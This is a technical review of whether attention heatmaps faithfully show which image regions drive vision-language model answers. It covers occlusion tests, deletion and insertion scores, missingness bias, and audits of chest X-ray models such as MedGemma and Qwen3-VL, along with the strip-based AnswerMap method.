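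This redundancy complicates any test that removes one thing at a time. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) explains that if two components of a model do the same job, removing either one has little effect, while removing both has a large one. The same applies to two sentences or two image patches, so a small effect from hiding one patch doesn't show that the model ignored it.

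Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items one after another until the decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, removing the items with the highest weights first should change the decision after few removals. This order usually needed fewer removals than a random one, but ranking items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often needed fewer still. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. In models with no encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Attention is a better guide when each vector still stands for one word, which fits what Jain and Wallace saw with their word-by-word encoder.

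### The polarity problem

Attention weights are always positive, so a map can show that a region received a lot of weight, but not whether its content counted for or against the answer.

Take a model that answers "yes" when asked whether a heart is enlarged. In a simplified version with a single attention layer, it gives a weight of 0.5 to the heart, 0.3 to a text label in the corner and 0.2 to the lungs. Their pushes on the margin are −2, +6 and +1. The margin is

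0.5 × (−2) + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = +1

and the map is brightest on the heart, although the heart counted toward "no". Removing the heart and sharing out its weight in proportion would raise the margin to 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = +4.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this kind of thing happens. Their test takes the word or image region with the largest explanation weight, removes it and records the change in the model's confidence in its original answer:

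ΔC = confidence before removal − confidence after removal

A case counts as a violation if the explanation gave the region a positive weight but confidence rises when the region is removed, so that ΔC, the drop in confidence, is negative. The results are averages over three ways of removing an item: deleting it, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a neutral token.

| Explanation | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images (VQA 2.0) |
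|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention weight × sign of its gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention weight × size of its gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention weight × full gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The middle rows help separate two causes. Adding only the sign leaves the ranking of the regions unchanged and corrects many of the directions. Adding only the size leaves every weight positive but changes which region ranks first, and it helps about as much or more. So the missing sign explains only some of the violations. Others probably occur because the brightest region has hardly any influence, so chance largely determines whether removing it raises or lowers confidence.

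The team also tested VisualBERT and LXMERT, two early relatives of today's vision-language models that use transformers to answer questions about images. The violation rate was 45.4% for raw attention from the last layer, 43.4% for attention rollout and 46.8% for randomly assigned weights, so neither attention method indicated the direction of the brightest region's effect much better than chance. Relevancy propagation, which uses gradients, brought the rate down to 21.2%. Attention was more informative for larger sets of regions. Removing the top 5% to 50% of regions by attention lowered confidence by 0.136 on average, compared with 0.028 for random regions.

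One weakness of the test is that it counts any rise in confidence as a violation, however small. A rate of 45% therefore doesn't mean that 45% of maps highlight strong evidence against the answer. Reporting the size of each change as well as its direction would distinguish the harmful cases from the trivial ones.

### Changing the weights and changing the answer

Jain and Wallace changed the weights and the answer stayed the same. The opposite can also happen, with the answer changing while the weights stay the same. People cite both as evidence that attention isn't explanation, but they support different conclusions. Here is the X-ray example again, with some changes:

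| Case | Weights (heart, label, lungs) | Pushes (heart, label, lungs) | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −2, +6, +1 | +1.0 | yes |
| All weight on the lungs | 0, 0, 1 | −2, +6, +1 | +1.0 | yes |
| More weight on the heart | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −2, +6, +1 | −0.9 | no |
| Different text on the label | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −2, +2, +1 | −0.2 | no |

Moving all the weight to the lungs leaves the margin at +1. The original weights were therefore not *necessary* for the answer, and the original map is not *unique*, since a completely different map goes with the same answer. The weights still matter, because putting 0.8 on the heart reverses the answer. The result also doesn't show that the original map misdescribes the original run. The label contributed +1.8 to the margin in that run, even though the model could have reached +1 without it.

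Changing the text on the label reverses the answer but leaves the attention map exactly the same. The weights are therefore not *sufficient* to determine the answer here, and someone who had only the map could not work out which answer the model gave. Whether the weights were necessary is unknown, because nobody has tried other weights. Attention still matters, since the label affects the answer only because the model gives it some weight. But the map can't explain why the two answers differ, because it is the same in both runs. The cause must lie in the content that the heads read or in the later processing, and one can separate the effects of these from those of the weights by exchanging weights and value vectors between the two runs.

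Both findings are about attention weights, but people usually want to know about image regions. A region can be necessary for an answer even if its weight at the answer position is not, because its information may also arrive through other patches or through the words of the question. A region that is bright on the map may still not be sufficient for the answer. This can be tested by hiding the rest of the image and checking whether the answer stays the same.

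*Exploring Implicit Visual Misunderstandings in Multimodal Large Language Models through Attention Analysis* (2025) comes close to showing the second finding in practice. Models received several images and a question about one of them, and the researchers shuffled the images five times. Attention picked out the right image about as reliably each time, with an average variance of at most 1%, while the accuracy of the answers varied much more. The paper presents this stability as an advantage of measuring attention, but it is a drawback for explaining answers, because whatever made the answers vary had little effect on the measure. However, these are averages over many questions, so they don't show that the map stayed the same in the cases where the answer changed.

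### What carries over to vision-language models

The polarity problem also applies to vision-language models, because every attention head in them uses softmax. The logic of necessity, sufficiency and uniqueness applies too, since it doesn't depend on the type of model. These models also allow even more alternative weights than the text classifiers did. A single head can have more than a thousand weights on the image and the margin is one number, so many sets of weights in that head must give the same margin. It takes experiments to find out how far apart those sets can be and whether a trained model would ever produce them.

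When Zhang and colleagues removed attention sinks, the map changed a great deal but most answers stayed the same. This extends Jain and Wallace's finding to current models, but only for tokens that contribute little content. It doesn't generalise to all attention on the image, because accuracy fell sharply when Gupta and colleagues blocked that attention in their fruit test.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried to make language models without vision use context better by adding a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before the softmax. At the strongest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. This made no difference in GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B, had effects that roughly cancelled out in OPT-1.3B, and may have done harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B, where they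 made only two runs. They conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does and doesn't control it. The intervention was too mild to support that conclusion in general. The shift was modest and applied equally to every head, and they confirmed it only for tokens five positions back, although they looked for effects on the output at distances of 40 to 90.

The most important lesson from the text classifiers is probably that the encoder mixes information across tokens, and there is new evidence of this in vision-language models. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used images of coloured squares and questions about which square was on a given side. Swapping image tokens with those of a second image switched the answer to the wrong colour when the swap covered both the squares and the strips of background around them. The paper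 concludes that the image encoder spreads information about the order of objects across background tokens. A bright patch of background in an attention map may therefore hold information the answer needs, and a bright patch on an object may affect the answer through information about the object's surroundings. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) similarly questions whether the vector at a given position still represents the original word after many layers of attention and MLP blocks.

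*Beyond Semantics* (2025) shuffled the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B before they entered the language part of the model, and accuracy dropped only slightly on four sets of questions. The result suggests that the order of the tokens matters little to this model, perhaps because their content already includes information about location. It doesn't show that the answers are unaffected by which tokens get the attention weight, because the study moved whole tokens, and each token's content could still attract attention in its new position. Jain and Wallace's shuffling test moved the weights and left the content where it was.

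The 2019 figures, such as a correlation of 0.37 or a decision that changes in 10% of cases, don't carry over to current models because they come from models with one attention layer (or two, in the sentence models) that pick from a short list of classes. Serrano and Smith warned that when a model can produce almost any text, almost any change might alter its output. Yes/no questions avoid this problem because the margin gives a clear point at which the answer changes. The violation rates for VisualBERT and LXMERT are more relevant, but those models also choose from a fixed list of answers, and the raw attention came only from the last layer. To find out how well a map from a current model identifies the regions behind its answer, one has to hide regions of the image and measure the margin in that model, with the same choice of layers and heads that produced the map.

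## Testing a map by hiding parts of the image

If an attention map shows which regions drove an answer, hiding the patches that are bright on the map should change the margin more than hiding the dark ones. Anyone who can edit the image and read the model's scores can check this.

### The occlusion map

Take a yes/no question and record the margin m on the original image. Then paint one patch grey, ask the same question and record the new margin m_i. The patch's effect is the drop

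δ_i = m − m_i

A positive drop means the patch supported "yes". If the model answered "no", the signs are reversed so that a positive drop still means support for the answer given. The test restores each patch before hiding the next, until it has covered every patch. The drops, laid out over the image, form the occlusion map. A 16 × 16 grid takes 256 runs plus the original one.

Attention weights and margin drops have different units, so it makes sense to compare their order. Spearman's rank correlation ρ is 1 if the two maps rank the patches identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here is an invented image with four patches:

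| Patch | Attention | Margin drop | Rank by attention | Rank by drop | Difference d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.0 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so with n = 4 patches

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 108/60 = −0.8

The heatmap would draw a viewer's eye to patch A, which hardly mattered, and leave patch D almost dark.

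A correlation has to be compared with a baseline. Shuffling the four attention weights among the patches gives −0.8 or lower in 4 of the 24 possible orders, so a single four-patch image is weak evidence. With hundreds of patches and hundreds of images, much weaker correlations can be distinguished from chance. Shuffling individual patches is a lenient control, though, because it breaks up the smooth blobs in real maps. Shifting the whole map sideways is stricter because it keeps the blobs intact. Using the map from another patient's X-ray is stricter still, because it reveals when a map highlights the middle of the chest on every X-ray.

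A low correlation could also mean that the test doesn't work. The test therefore needs a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to find the relevant region and checking whether that model passes.

Attention weights can't be negative, so it is arguably fairer to compare them with the absolute value of each drop. A patch with a drop of −0.9 ranks last on the signed map but may rank first on the unsigned one. If the model barely uses the image, all the drops are close to zero and their order is mostly noise. Text-only agreement (the share of answers that stay the same with a blank image) is therefore worth measuring before computing any correlation.

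Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two scores based on a series of edits to the image. For the *deletion* score, one removes regions in order from brightest to darkest on the map and plots the model's confidence in its answer after each removal. If the map is good, confidence should drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For the *insertion* score, one starts with a blurred or empty image and adds the regions back in the same order, and a larger area is better.

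Suppose the original margin in the four-patch example is +1.0 and hiding several patches lowers it by the sum of their individual drops. Removing patches in order of attention gives margins of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and −0.2, and the average height of the curve is 0.725. Removing them in order of their true effect gives 1.0, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.2, with an average height of 0.05. The answer changes after four removals in the first order and after two in the second. In practice, the combined drop often differs from the sum, which is the main reason to run these tests as well as the single-patch one.

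### Agreement with an expert's box

Other scores compare the map with a region that an expert has marked. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the *pointing game*, in which a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies on the object. *There and Back Again* (2020) also accepts points up to 15 pixels away. Only the brightest point counts, so an otherwise good map scores a miss if that point is an attention sink in the background.

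*Attribution mass inside the mask* uses the whole map. For a marked region R and map values M_i, it is

Σ_{i in R} M_i / Σ_i M_i

If a map spreads attention evenly over the image, its mass inside the mask equals the mask's share of the image area. A mass of 0.20 is therefore four times the value for an even map if the mask covers 5% of the image, and half that value if the mask covers 40%.

Both scores measure how plausible a map looks to an expert, so they can penalise a faithful one. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a classifier recognises a car from the road it is on, and a map that correctly highlights the road loses points for missing the car.

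Hiding the expert's region tests whether the model itself depends on it, without using a map. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, using 452 chest X-rays in which a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding named in the question. Blacking out the box changed 33.5% of the correct answers of MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical model, and 17.5% of those of Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose model. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, so none of its answers changed.

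Some of those changes might have happened wherever the black rectangle went, so the team also placed one of the same size elsewhere. A rectangle in the corner farthest from the box changed 5.6% of MedGemma-1.5's correct answers. One at an anatomically matched position, usually the mirror image of the box on the other side of the chest, changed 15.3%. Covering the box changed more answers than either control, but how many more depends heavily on the control. The mirrored position is not clearly the better choice, because some diseases affect both lungs. Answers about edema (fluid in the lungs) were the least stable under that control in all three multimodal models that used the image.

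The most accurate system in that study on questions about findings was a simple classifier that received image features and no text. Hiding the box changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. Since the classifier had only the image to use, there must have been enough evidence outside the box or in what remained around its edges. A map that highlighted the box would have looked excellent for this classifier but would have explained little about why it gave its answers.

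One way around the problem is to keep only cases where the region the expert marked is also what caused the model's answer. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, began with questions that a model had answered correctly. They used an image editor to remove the finding from inside the radiologist's box and kept the case if the answer changed. Then they edited everything outside the box and kept the case only if the answer stayed the same. This left 3,940 cases, across six models and two ways of answering, in which overlap with the box is a reasonable measure of faithfulness. Even on these cases, none of the 11 existing mapping methods they tried was reliable. The filter discards cases where a model used the wrong evidence or had the right evidence in two places, so a method's score can't show how it would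 handle those.

### What hiding a patch does to the model

An X-ray with a grey square in it is unlike nearly everything in a model's training data, so the square itself may change the model's answer. Researchers call this *missingness bias*. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that an image classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they blacked out patches away from the tumor, the classifier switched to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. Someone using an occlusion test would wrongly conclude that those patches contained evidence of a tumor.

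Their measure of the bias compares how often the model gives each answer on masked and unmasked images:

bias = D_KL(answer frequencies on masked images ‖ answer frequencies on clean images)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is 0 when the two sets of frequencies are the same. If a model labels half of the clean images "healthy" and 90% of the masked ones, the bias is about 0.37. The same check takes little effort for a vision-language model and involves hiding random patches on a few hundred images and seeing whether the share of "yes" answers changes. One reason to expect a change is that when Lotfinia and colleagues replaced X-rays with noise or a photo of a cat, every answer that the three multimodal models that normally used the image gave to a question about a finding was "no".

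Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by training a small linear layer on the model's output scores, so that the corrected answer on a masked image matches the original answer on the clean one. They recommend a separate correction for each fraction of the image hidden. Correcting the bias matters more for deletion curves than for single-patch maps. If the bias lowers the margin by the same 0.3 whichever patch is hidden, the order of the drops and ρ stay the same. On a deletion curve, the hidden area grows at every step, and the bias can grow with it. A drawback is that the layer is trained to restore the original answer even on masked images where the decisive evidence is hidden.

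#### The choice of fill

The fill used to hide part of an image can itself affect the model's answer. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that adding an oval region to a plain canvas could make a classifier report a balloon, so they used a blurred canvas for insertion. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) found that changing the fill altered both the maps and their deletion-type scores, and it advises against using these methods in practice. Its advice concerns convolutional networks, an older kind of image classifier.

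On chest X-rays, the fill used to hide a region can itself resemble disease. A grey square over a dark lung can look like an abnormal opacity, and a black one can look like air. *CheXthought* (2026) blacked out the relevant region on X-rays and checked whether Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking still reported the finding. The model never reported an enlarged heart after the region was hidden, but it still reported pneumothorax, which is air trapped outside the lung, in 41.6% of cases. Such a result is usually taken to mean that the model relied on something other than the hidden region. For pneumothorax, the black patch might also have looked like the trapped air, and repeating the test with another fill would help to distinguish the two explanations. Fluid around the lungs looks white, so a black patch wouldn't resemble it, yet the model still reported it in 75% of cases.

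In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of removing image content from Qwen3-VL-4B, using 100 yes/no questions about objects in photos. They first removed the whole image while keeping the question. If removal works properly, the model should give the same answer probabilities as when it receives only text.

| How the image was removed | Divergence from the text-only answer |
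|---|---|
| Blocking attention to the image tokens | 0.37 |
| Replacing tokens with an average image token | 1.38 |
| Replacing tokens with a padding token | 1.45 |
| Tokens from a black image | 2.72 |
| Tokens from a blurred image | 3.14 |
| Tokens from a grey image | 3.27 |

So a grey image is very different from no image, at least in this model. The team then used each removal method to score how strongly every answer relied on language habits instead of the picture. The scores shifted, but the ranking of the 100 questions barely changed (the rank correlations with the first method were 0.947 or higher). This supports comparisons between questions. But an occlusion map depends on the ranking of *patches within one image*, and this result doesn't show whether that ranking is equally stable.

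Blocking attention can also mislead, depending on where in the model it is done. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommend transformers for this kind of test because patches can be dropped from the input instead of painted over. In the second paper's examples, a vision transformer still classified images correctly without the dropped patches, while a convolutional network misclassified painted versions. (The classifier that stopped detecting the tumor was also a transformer, but its patches had been painted black.) In a vision-language model, dropping a patch before the image encoder removes its content, but once the encoder has mixed the patches, the test measures the effect of one token rather than of that part of the image.

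The size of the masked patches also affects the result. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) used maps of an image classifier's evidence to choose what to mask. Masking the task-relevant regions generally reduced accuracy more than random masking did, as expected. On a finer 56 × 56 grid, random masking sometimes reduced it more, which the paper attributes to the masked images being unnatural. Scattering many tiny squares over a picture probably disturbs it more than covering the same area in one piece.

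#### Evidence in two places

Image patches can be redundant in the same way as sentences in a text. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked about fluid around the lungs if it detects fluid on either side, and a patient has it on both. Hiding one side doesn't change the answer, because the fluid on the other side is enough. The occlusion map is therefore blank, and the test doesn't support an attention map that correctly highlights both sides.

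Such redundancy is common in at least one field. *GCE-MIL* (Li and Su, 2026) studied classifiers for microscope slides of tissue, which contain thousands of patches. It looked for small sets of patches that preserved the classifier's decision on their own, with its probability falling by at most 0.05. With sets of eight patches, 72.7% of slides had at least two such sets with no patch in common. Removing the patches with the most attention lowered the F1 score by only 0.033, averaged over nine datasets and nine kinds of model, as one would expect if other patches held the same evidence. Keeping only those patches lowered the score by 0.078, so they weren't enough by themselves either.

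The simplest safeguard is to run both tests, hiding first the bright region and then everything else. A more thorough approach is to hide many random combinations of patches. RISE does this and scores each location by the model's average confidence over all the masks that leave it visible. In the example with fluid on both sides, suppose the confidence is 1 if either side is visible and 0 otherwise, and each side is hidden independently half the time. An irrelevant patch then scores 0.75, because at least one side is visible in three quarters of the masks, while each of the two sides scores 1. Both sides therefore stand out on the map, but this method requires hundreds or thousands of runs, on images with much more missing from them.

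### The chest X-ray audit of July 2026

Sadanandan and Behzadan applied these tests to the kind of heatmap that shows a bright heart next to the words "cardiomegaly present". They mainly tested MedGemma-4B, a medical model, in its original form and two fine-tuned versions. Both versions used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The targeted version applied LoRA to layers 15 to 19, and the full version applied it to all 34. They also tested LLaVA-Rad, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B and the specialist CheXagent-2-3b. They used two chest X-ray classifiers, a DenseNet and a ResNet, as positive controls and made their maps with Grad-CAM.

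The audit had three axes:

- **Overlap with boxes.** On 637 X-rays from the PadChest collection, they compared the brightest tenth of each attention map with the radiologist's box, and with boxes that they had shifted, moved far away or resized at random.
- **Agreement with outlines.** On 643 cases from CheXlocalize, covering ten findings, they used radiologists' pixel-level masks to compute pointing-game hits and attribution mass. The control here was a shuffled pairing of maps and masks.
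- **Occlusion.** Back on PadChest, they hid each patch with a grey fill, recorded the change in margin and correlated the result with the attention map.

The attention maps show attention from the last text position, averaged over all heads. For the box test, they were also averaged over layers 10 to 20. The table below gives the occlusion results, and its last two columns give the share of each map that fell inside the radiologist's box.

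| Model | Correlation ρ | Occlusion map in box | Attention map in box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, original | −0.098 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma-4B, targeted LoRA | −0.050 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma-4B, full LoRA | −0.168 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| LLaVA-Rad | +0.137 | 0.005 | 0.066 |

All five correlations differ from zero by more than sampling error would explain. For MedGemma, the patches that affected the answer lay inside the box more often than the patches that drew attention, so the model used the marked region somewhat better than its heatmap suggests. Qwen3-VL is more worrying because a fifth of its attention fell inside the box, but only 3% of the measured effect on the answer did. Its map would look more sensible to a radiologist than the model's behaviour justifies.

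LLaVA-Rad has the only positive correlation and is the least grounded of the five models. Its text-only agreement is 99.1%, so its occlusion map consists of tiny drops, and a correlation with their order means little. Sadanandan and Behzadan also cite its share inside the box, 0.005 in the table, as a sign that the model barely uses the image. This is weaker evidence than the 99.1%, because a model that relies heavily on other regions could equally have a low share inside the box.

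Attention also did poorly on the box test. Original MedGemma's attention overlapped less with the true box (a score of 0.037) than with the shifted box (0.042), the randomly sized box (0.048) or the distant box (0.052). Averaging over other groups of layers didn't fix this. On CheXlocalize, no mapping method put more than 22% of its mass inside the radiologist's mask for any of the vision-language models.

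CheXagent has no attention map to test, so Sadanandan and Behzadan hid the area inside the radiologist's box and compared the change in margin with the change from hiding a random region of the same size. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, with a confidence interval that included zero. On VinDr-CXR, another collection of X-rays with radiologists' boxes, it was 0.568 with a grey fill and 0.692 with a blur. The larger effect under blur makes it unlikely that the model was reacting to grey squares as if they were disease. The same model can evidently depend on the marked region in one dataset and not in another.

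### How far the audit's numbers go

A correlation of −0.1 is close to zero, which is good evidence that the attention map doesn't rank patches by their influence on the answer. It is not a reason to read the map in reverse and trust the dark areas. For original MedGemma, attention had a stronger negative correlation, −0.263, with the unsigned size of the drops. This may be because attention sinks tend to occupy background patches, and hiding those patches has little effect. Nobody has tested that explanation on these models.

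The correlation isn't negative on every dataset either. On 300 questions from VinDr-CXR, the correlations for the three MedGemma versions were +0.061, +0.061 and +0.053. Sadanandan and Behzadan take the change of sign as another reason to distrust the maps, which seems right. The results on both datasets fit the claim that attention is nearly unrelated to cause, but the claim that attention runs opposite to cause is too strong.

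The CheXlocalize results are more favorable to attention than the 22% ceiling suggests. In all three MedGemma versions, raw attention put more of its mass inside the true mask than inside shuffled masks, by 0.043 to 0.066. Fine-tuning increased raw attention's pointing-game hit rate from 7.2% to 42.9%. So these maps contain some information about where the finding is, even though they don't show which patches the answer depended on.

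Both classifiers used as positive controls beat their shuffled controls on every measure, with p-values below 0.0001, so the tests can detect localisation on these images. But one classifier put only 0.209 of its mass inside the mask, about the same as the best vision-language result of 0.214, which means a figure of 22% can't count as a failure by itself. The insertion test has the same problem. The DenseNet's map beat a random order by 0.024 (0.690 against 0.666), and the differences for the vision-language models, though described as uniformly small, reached the same size.

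The grids were also coarse. Each patch in the 16 × 16 grid covers 0.4% of the image, and Qwen3-VL's patches were four times as large because it was tested with an 8 × 8 grid to save memory. A small nodule can occupy a fraction of one patch, which blurs both the attention map and the occlusion map. An enlarged heart spans many patches, and hiding any one of them leaves the outline easy to recognise, so the drops can be small even across the region the model used. Hiding blocks of several patches, or the whole heart, would show whether this redundancy accounts for some of the weak correlations.

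The audit doesn't report an occlusion correlation for either of the two classifiers, so its positive control doesn't cover its best-known result. If the DenseNet's map correlated at +0.4 with its own occlusion map, using the same grid and grey fill, MedGemma's near-zero values would be strong evidence against its attention maps. A DenseNet correlation of only +0.05 would shift much of the blame from the attention maps to the test.

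## Which maps pass the tests

Putting several kinds of map through the same test can show whether a failure comes from the map or the test. If attention maps fail where other maps succeed, the test is probably not the problem. *AnswerMap* (2026) makes this comparison and introduces a map that uses no attention weights.

### A map made from strips

The method cuts the image into K horizontal and K vertical strips. It shows the model each strip alone and asks whether the thing in the user's query, such as "a truck number 14 on a snow bank", is present in it. From the model's scores for the two possible answers, z_yes and z_no, it computes the probability of "yes":

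p = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Each cell of the map lies where a row crosses a column, and its value is the product of their probabilities:

M_ij = p_i(row) × p_j(column)

Suppose three rows get probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, and three columns get 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8. The cell in the middle row and right column gets 0.72, and no other cell gets more than 0.18.

An 8 × 8 map takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for an occlusion map on the same grid. The method uses only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so the team could also make maps for the closed model GPT-6-sol through its commercial interface.

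Occlusion measures whether the model still gives its answer without a patch, while the strip method measures whether it can recognise the thing from one strip alone. The strip method can therefore detect evidence that appears in two places, such as fluid around both lungs, which occlusion may miss.

The multiplication causes an error when the query matches two objects. If one is at the top left and the other at the bottom right, the map also highlights the empty cells at the top right and bottom left, because their rows and columns both got a "yes". Strips can also be too thin for the model to recognise anything in them. Multiplying a map made with three strips each way by one made with five gives finer boundaries for the same 16 runs while keeping the strips wide.

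### The agreement and deletion tests

In the agreement test, the team asked the model for the coordinates of a described object and checked how bright each map was at the point the model gave. The AUC score is the probability that the map ranks the cell containing that point above a random cell, so 0.5 is chance. In the deletion test, the team greyed out the eight brightest of the 64 cells and counted how many of the model's correct answers changed.

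The main model was Qwen3-VL-4B. The agreement test used 800 object descriptions from RefCOCOg. The deletion test used TextVQA, which has questions about writing in photos, and GQA, which has questions about objects and their relations.

| Map | Agreement (AUC) | TextVQA answers changed | GQA answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip map, 8 × 8 | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
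| Relevancy propagation | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, "best" layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Combining three and five strips raised the strip map's AUC to 0.853 and left its TextVQA result about the same, at 52.3%.

Attention does carry some information on TextVQA, where hiding the region it highlights changed more than twice as many answers as hiding a random region. On GQA, it was no better than random. Blurred squares gave nearly the same TextVQA results as grey ones, so the fill colour doesn't explain the difference between attention and random regions there.

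Passing the agreement test is weak evidence of faithfulness. The test compares the model's answers to two nearly identical questions, "Is it in this strip?" and "Where is it?" A model could answer both consistently even if neither answer had anything to do with how it answered a third question.

The deletion test is better evidence, but the strip map has only a small lead over plain occlusion on it. On the three other models tested (Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-30B and InternVL3.5-8B), the lead was less than one percentage point. The strip map's main advantage in this test is that it needs only a quarter as many runs as occlusion. The large gap is between attention maps and maps that use the model's output or its gradients.

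*AnswerMap* also argues, correctly, that its map must depend on the image. Every strip comes with the same question, so a general tendency to answer "yes" can brighten the whole map but can't move the bright spot. A blank image did produce a flat map. However, the original answer may not have depended on the image, because a model could answer from language habits and still recognise the object when shown a strip. The map's highest value did not predict whether an answer had needed the image (AUC 0.49).

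The team removed the image entirely to find out which TextVQA answers needed it. Hiding the strip map's region changed 57.4% of the answers that needed the image, but also 22.0% of those that had stayed the same without it. Hiding random regions changed only 2.4% of that second group. An answer that stays the same without the image can therefore still depend on part of the image when it is present. Perhaps the model falls back on a usual guess when it has no image, but reads other text when only the relevant text is hidden.

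A map can also be faithful when the model's answer is wrong. When the model wrongly said that an absent object was in a photo, hiding the region highlighted by the strip map reversed the answer in 69.5% of cases, compared with 11.2% for a random region.

When the model received an enlarged crop of the map's bright region alongside the image, it corrected 21 of its 42 wrong TextVQA answers. With a random crop, it corrected 16. The choice of region therefore accounts for about five of the 21 corrections, so the paper should be more cautious in claiming that the map "fixes half of the model's wrong answers".

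### How the "best" attention layer was chosen

The "best" layer, layer 15, scored lower on agreement than the last layer, 0.380 against 0.464, apparently because the team selected it using a different measure. They compared all 36 layers on 200 of the 800 RefCOCOg descriptions. Layer 15 does beat the last layer on how well the map's centre of mass follows the model's point from image to image, with a correlation of 0.224 against −0.036. AUC, the agreement measure, depends on how bright the map is at the point itself.

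On Qwen3-VL-8B, the selected layer reached an AUC of 0.634, so 0.38 is not an upper limit for attention. The claim that attention is at or below chance "even at the best of its 36 layers" is too strong.

Attention sinks can't be the only reason for the poor agreement, although the paper attributes it to them. AUC depends only on how the cells rank, so four extremely bright patches among 200 could lower it by only about 0.02. For AUC to fall to 0.38, the object's cell must often have ranked below ordinary background too.

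The comparison also leaves out the most promising kind of attention map, which uses localization heads chosen in advance. The team instead chose heads separately for each image, which Kang and colleagues had already found to work poorly, and the result was no better than chance.

### X-rays where the decisive region is known

Xiong and colleagues scored maps on their filtered cases, in which the radiologist's box marks what caused the model's answer. For 1,880 of these cases, the model answered "yes" or "no" directly. The team turned each map into a box and computed its intersection over union (IoU) with the radiologist's box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Each column shows one of three collections of chest X-rays, and the scores are averages over the models.

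| Map | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 15.9% | 6.9% | 14.3% |
| Attention rollout | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| Occlusion | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| MedFocus (the paper's own method) | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

Gradient-weighted attention has the highest score of the 11 existing methods on two of the three collections, ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, but this doesn't show that it locates what the radiologist marked. Its boxes contained nearly all of the radiologist's box every time, and most of the area they covered lay outside it. Drawing a box around nearly the whole X-ray would give the same result.

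Part of the problem is how the maps are turned into boxes. The scores above use one fixed threshold for every method. When the team tuned the threshold for each method and model on 144 separate questions, attention's average IoU rose from 14.0% to 25.3%, and occlusion's rose from 20.4% to 25.8%. Most of the gap between them had come from the threshold. Both scores are still low. A variant of MedFocus that used an object detector to propose regions picked boxes that almost always contained the radiologist's whole box, and scored 27.7%.

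MedFocus itself starts from named parts of the anatomy. It outlines 11 regions, such as the left lung and the heart, blacks out the box around each one (and around some combinations), and measures how much less likely the original output becomes:

Δ_c = Σ_t max(0, log p(y_t | original image) − log p(y_t | region c hidden))

The sum is over the words y_t of the output. The method uses the region with the largest Δ_c as the explanation. If hiding a region never lowers the output's probability by more than about a quarter, as measured by Δ_c, the method returns the whole image.

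This method is occlusion with large, meaningful patches. Its success fits the suspicion that a fine grid underestimates evidence spread over a whole organ. But the 11 regions come from ImaGenome, which probably helps the method on that dataset. On VinDr-CXR, where the radiologists' boxes are much smaller, it beat ordinary occlusion by only 1.3 points.

The formula also affects another of the paper's findings, that MedFocus returned the whole image less often when the models reasoned step by step. The paper takes this as a sign that reasoning makes the models rely more on anatomy. However, Δ_c adds up the drops in probability over every word and ignores the rises, so it tends to grow with the length of the output. If each of 100 words becomes 0.3% less likely, the total passes the cut-off.

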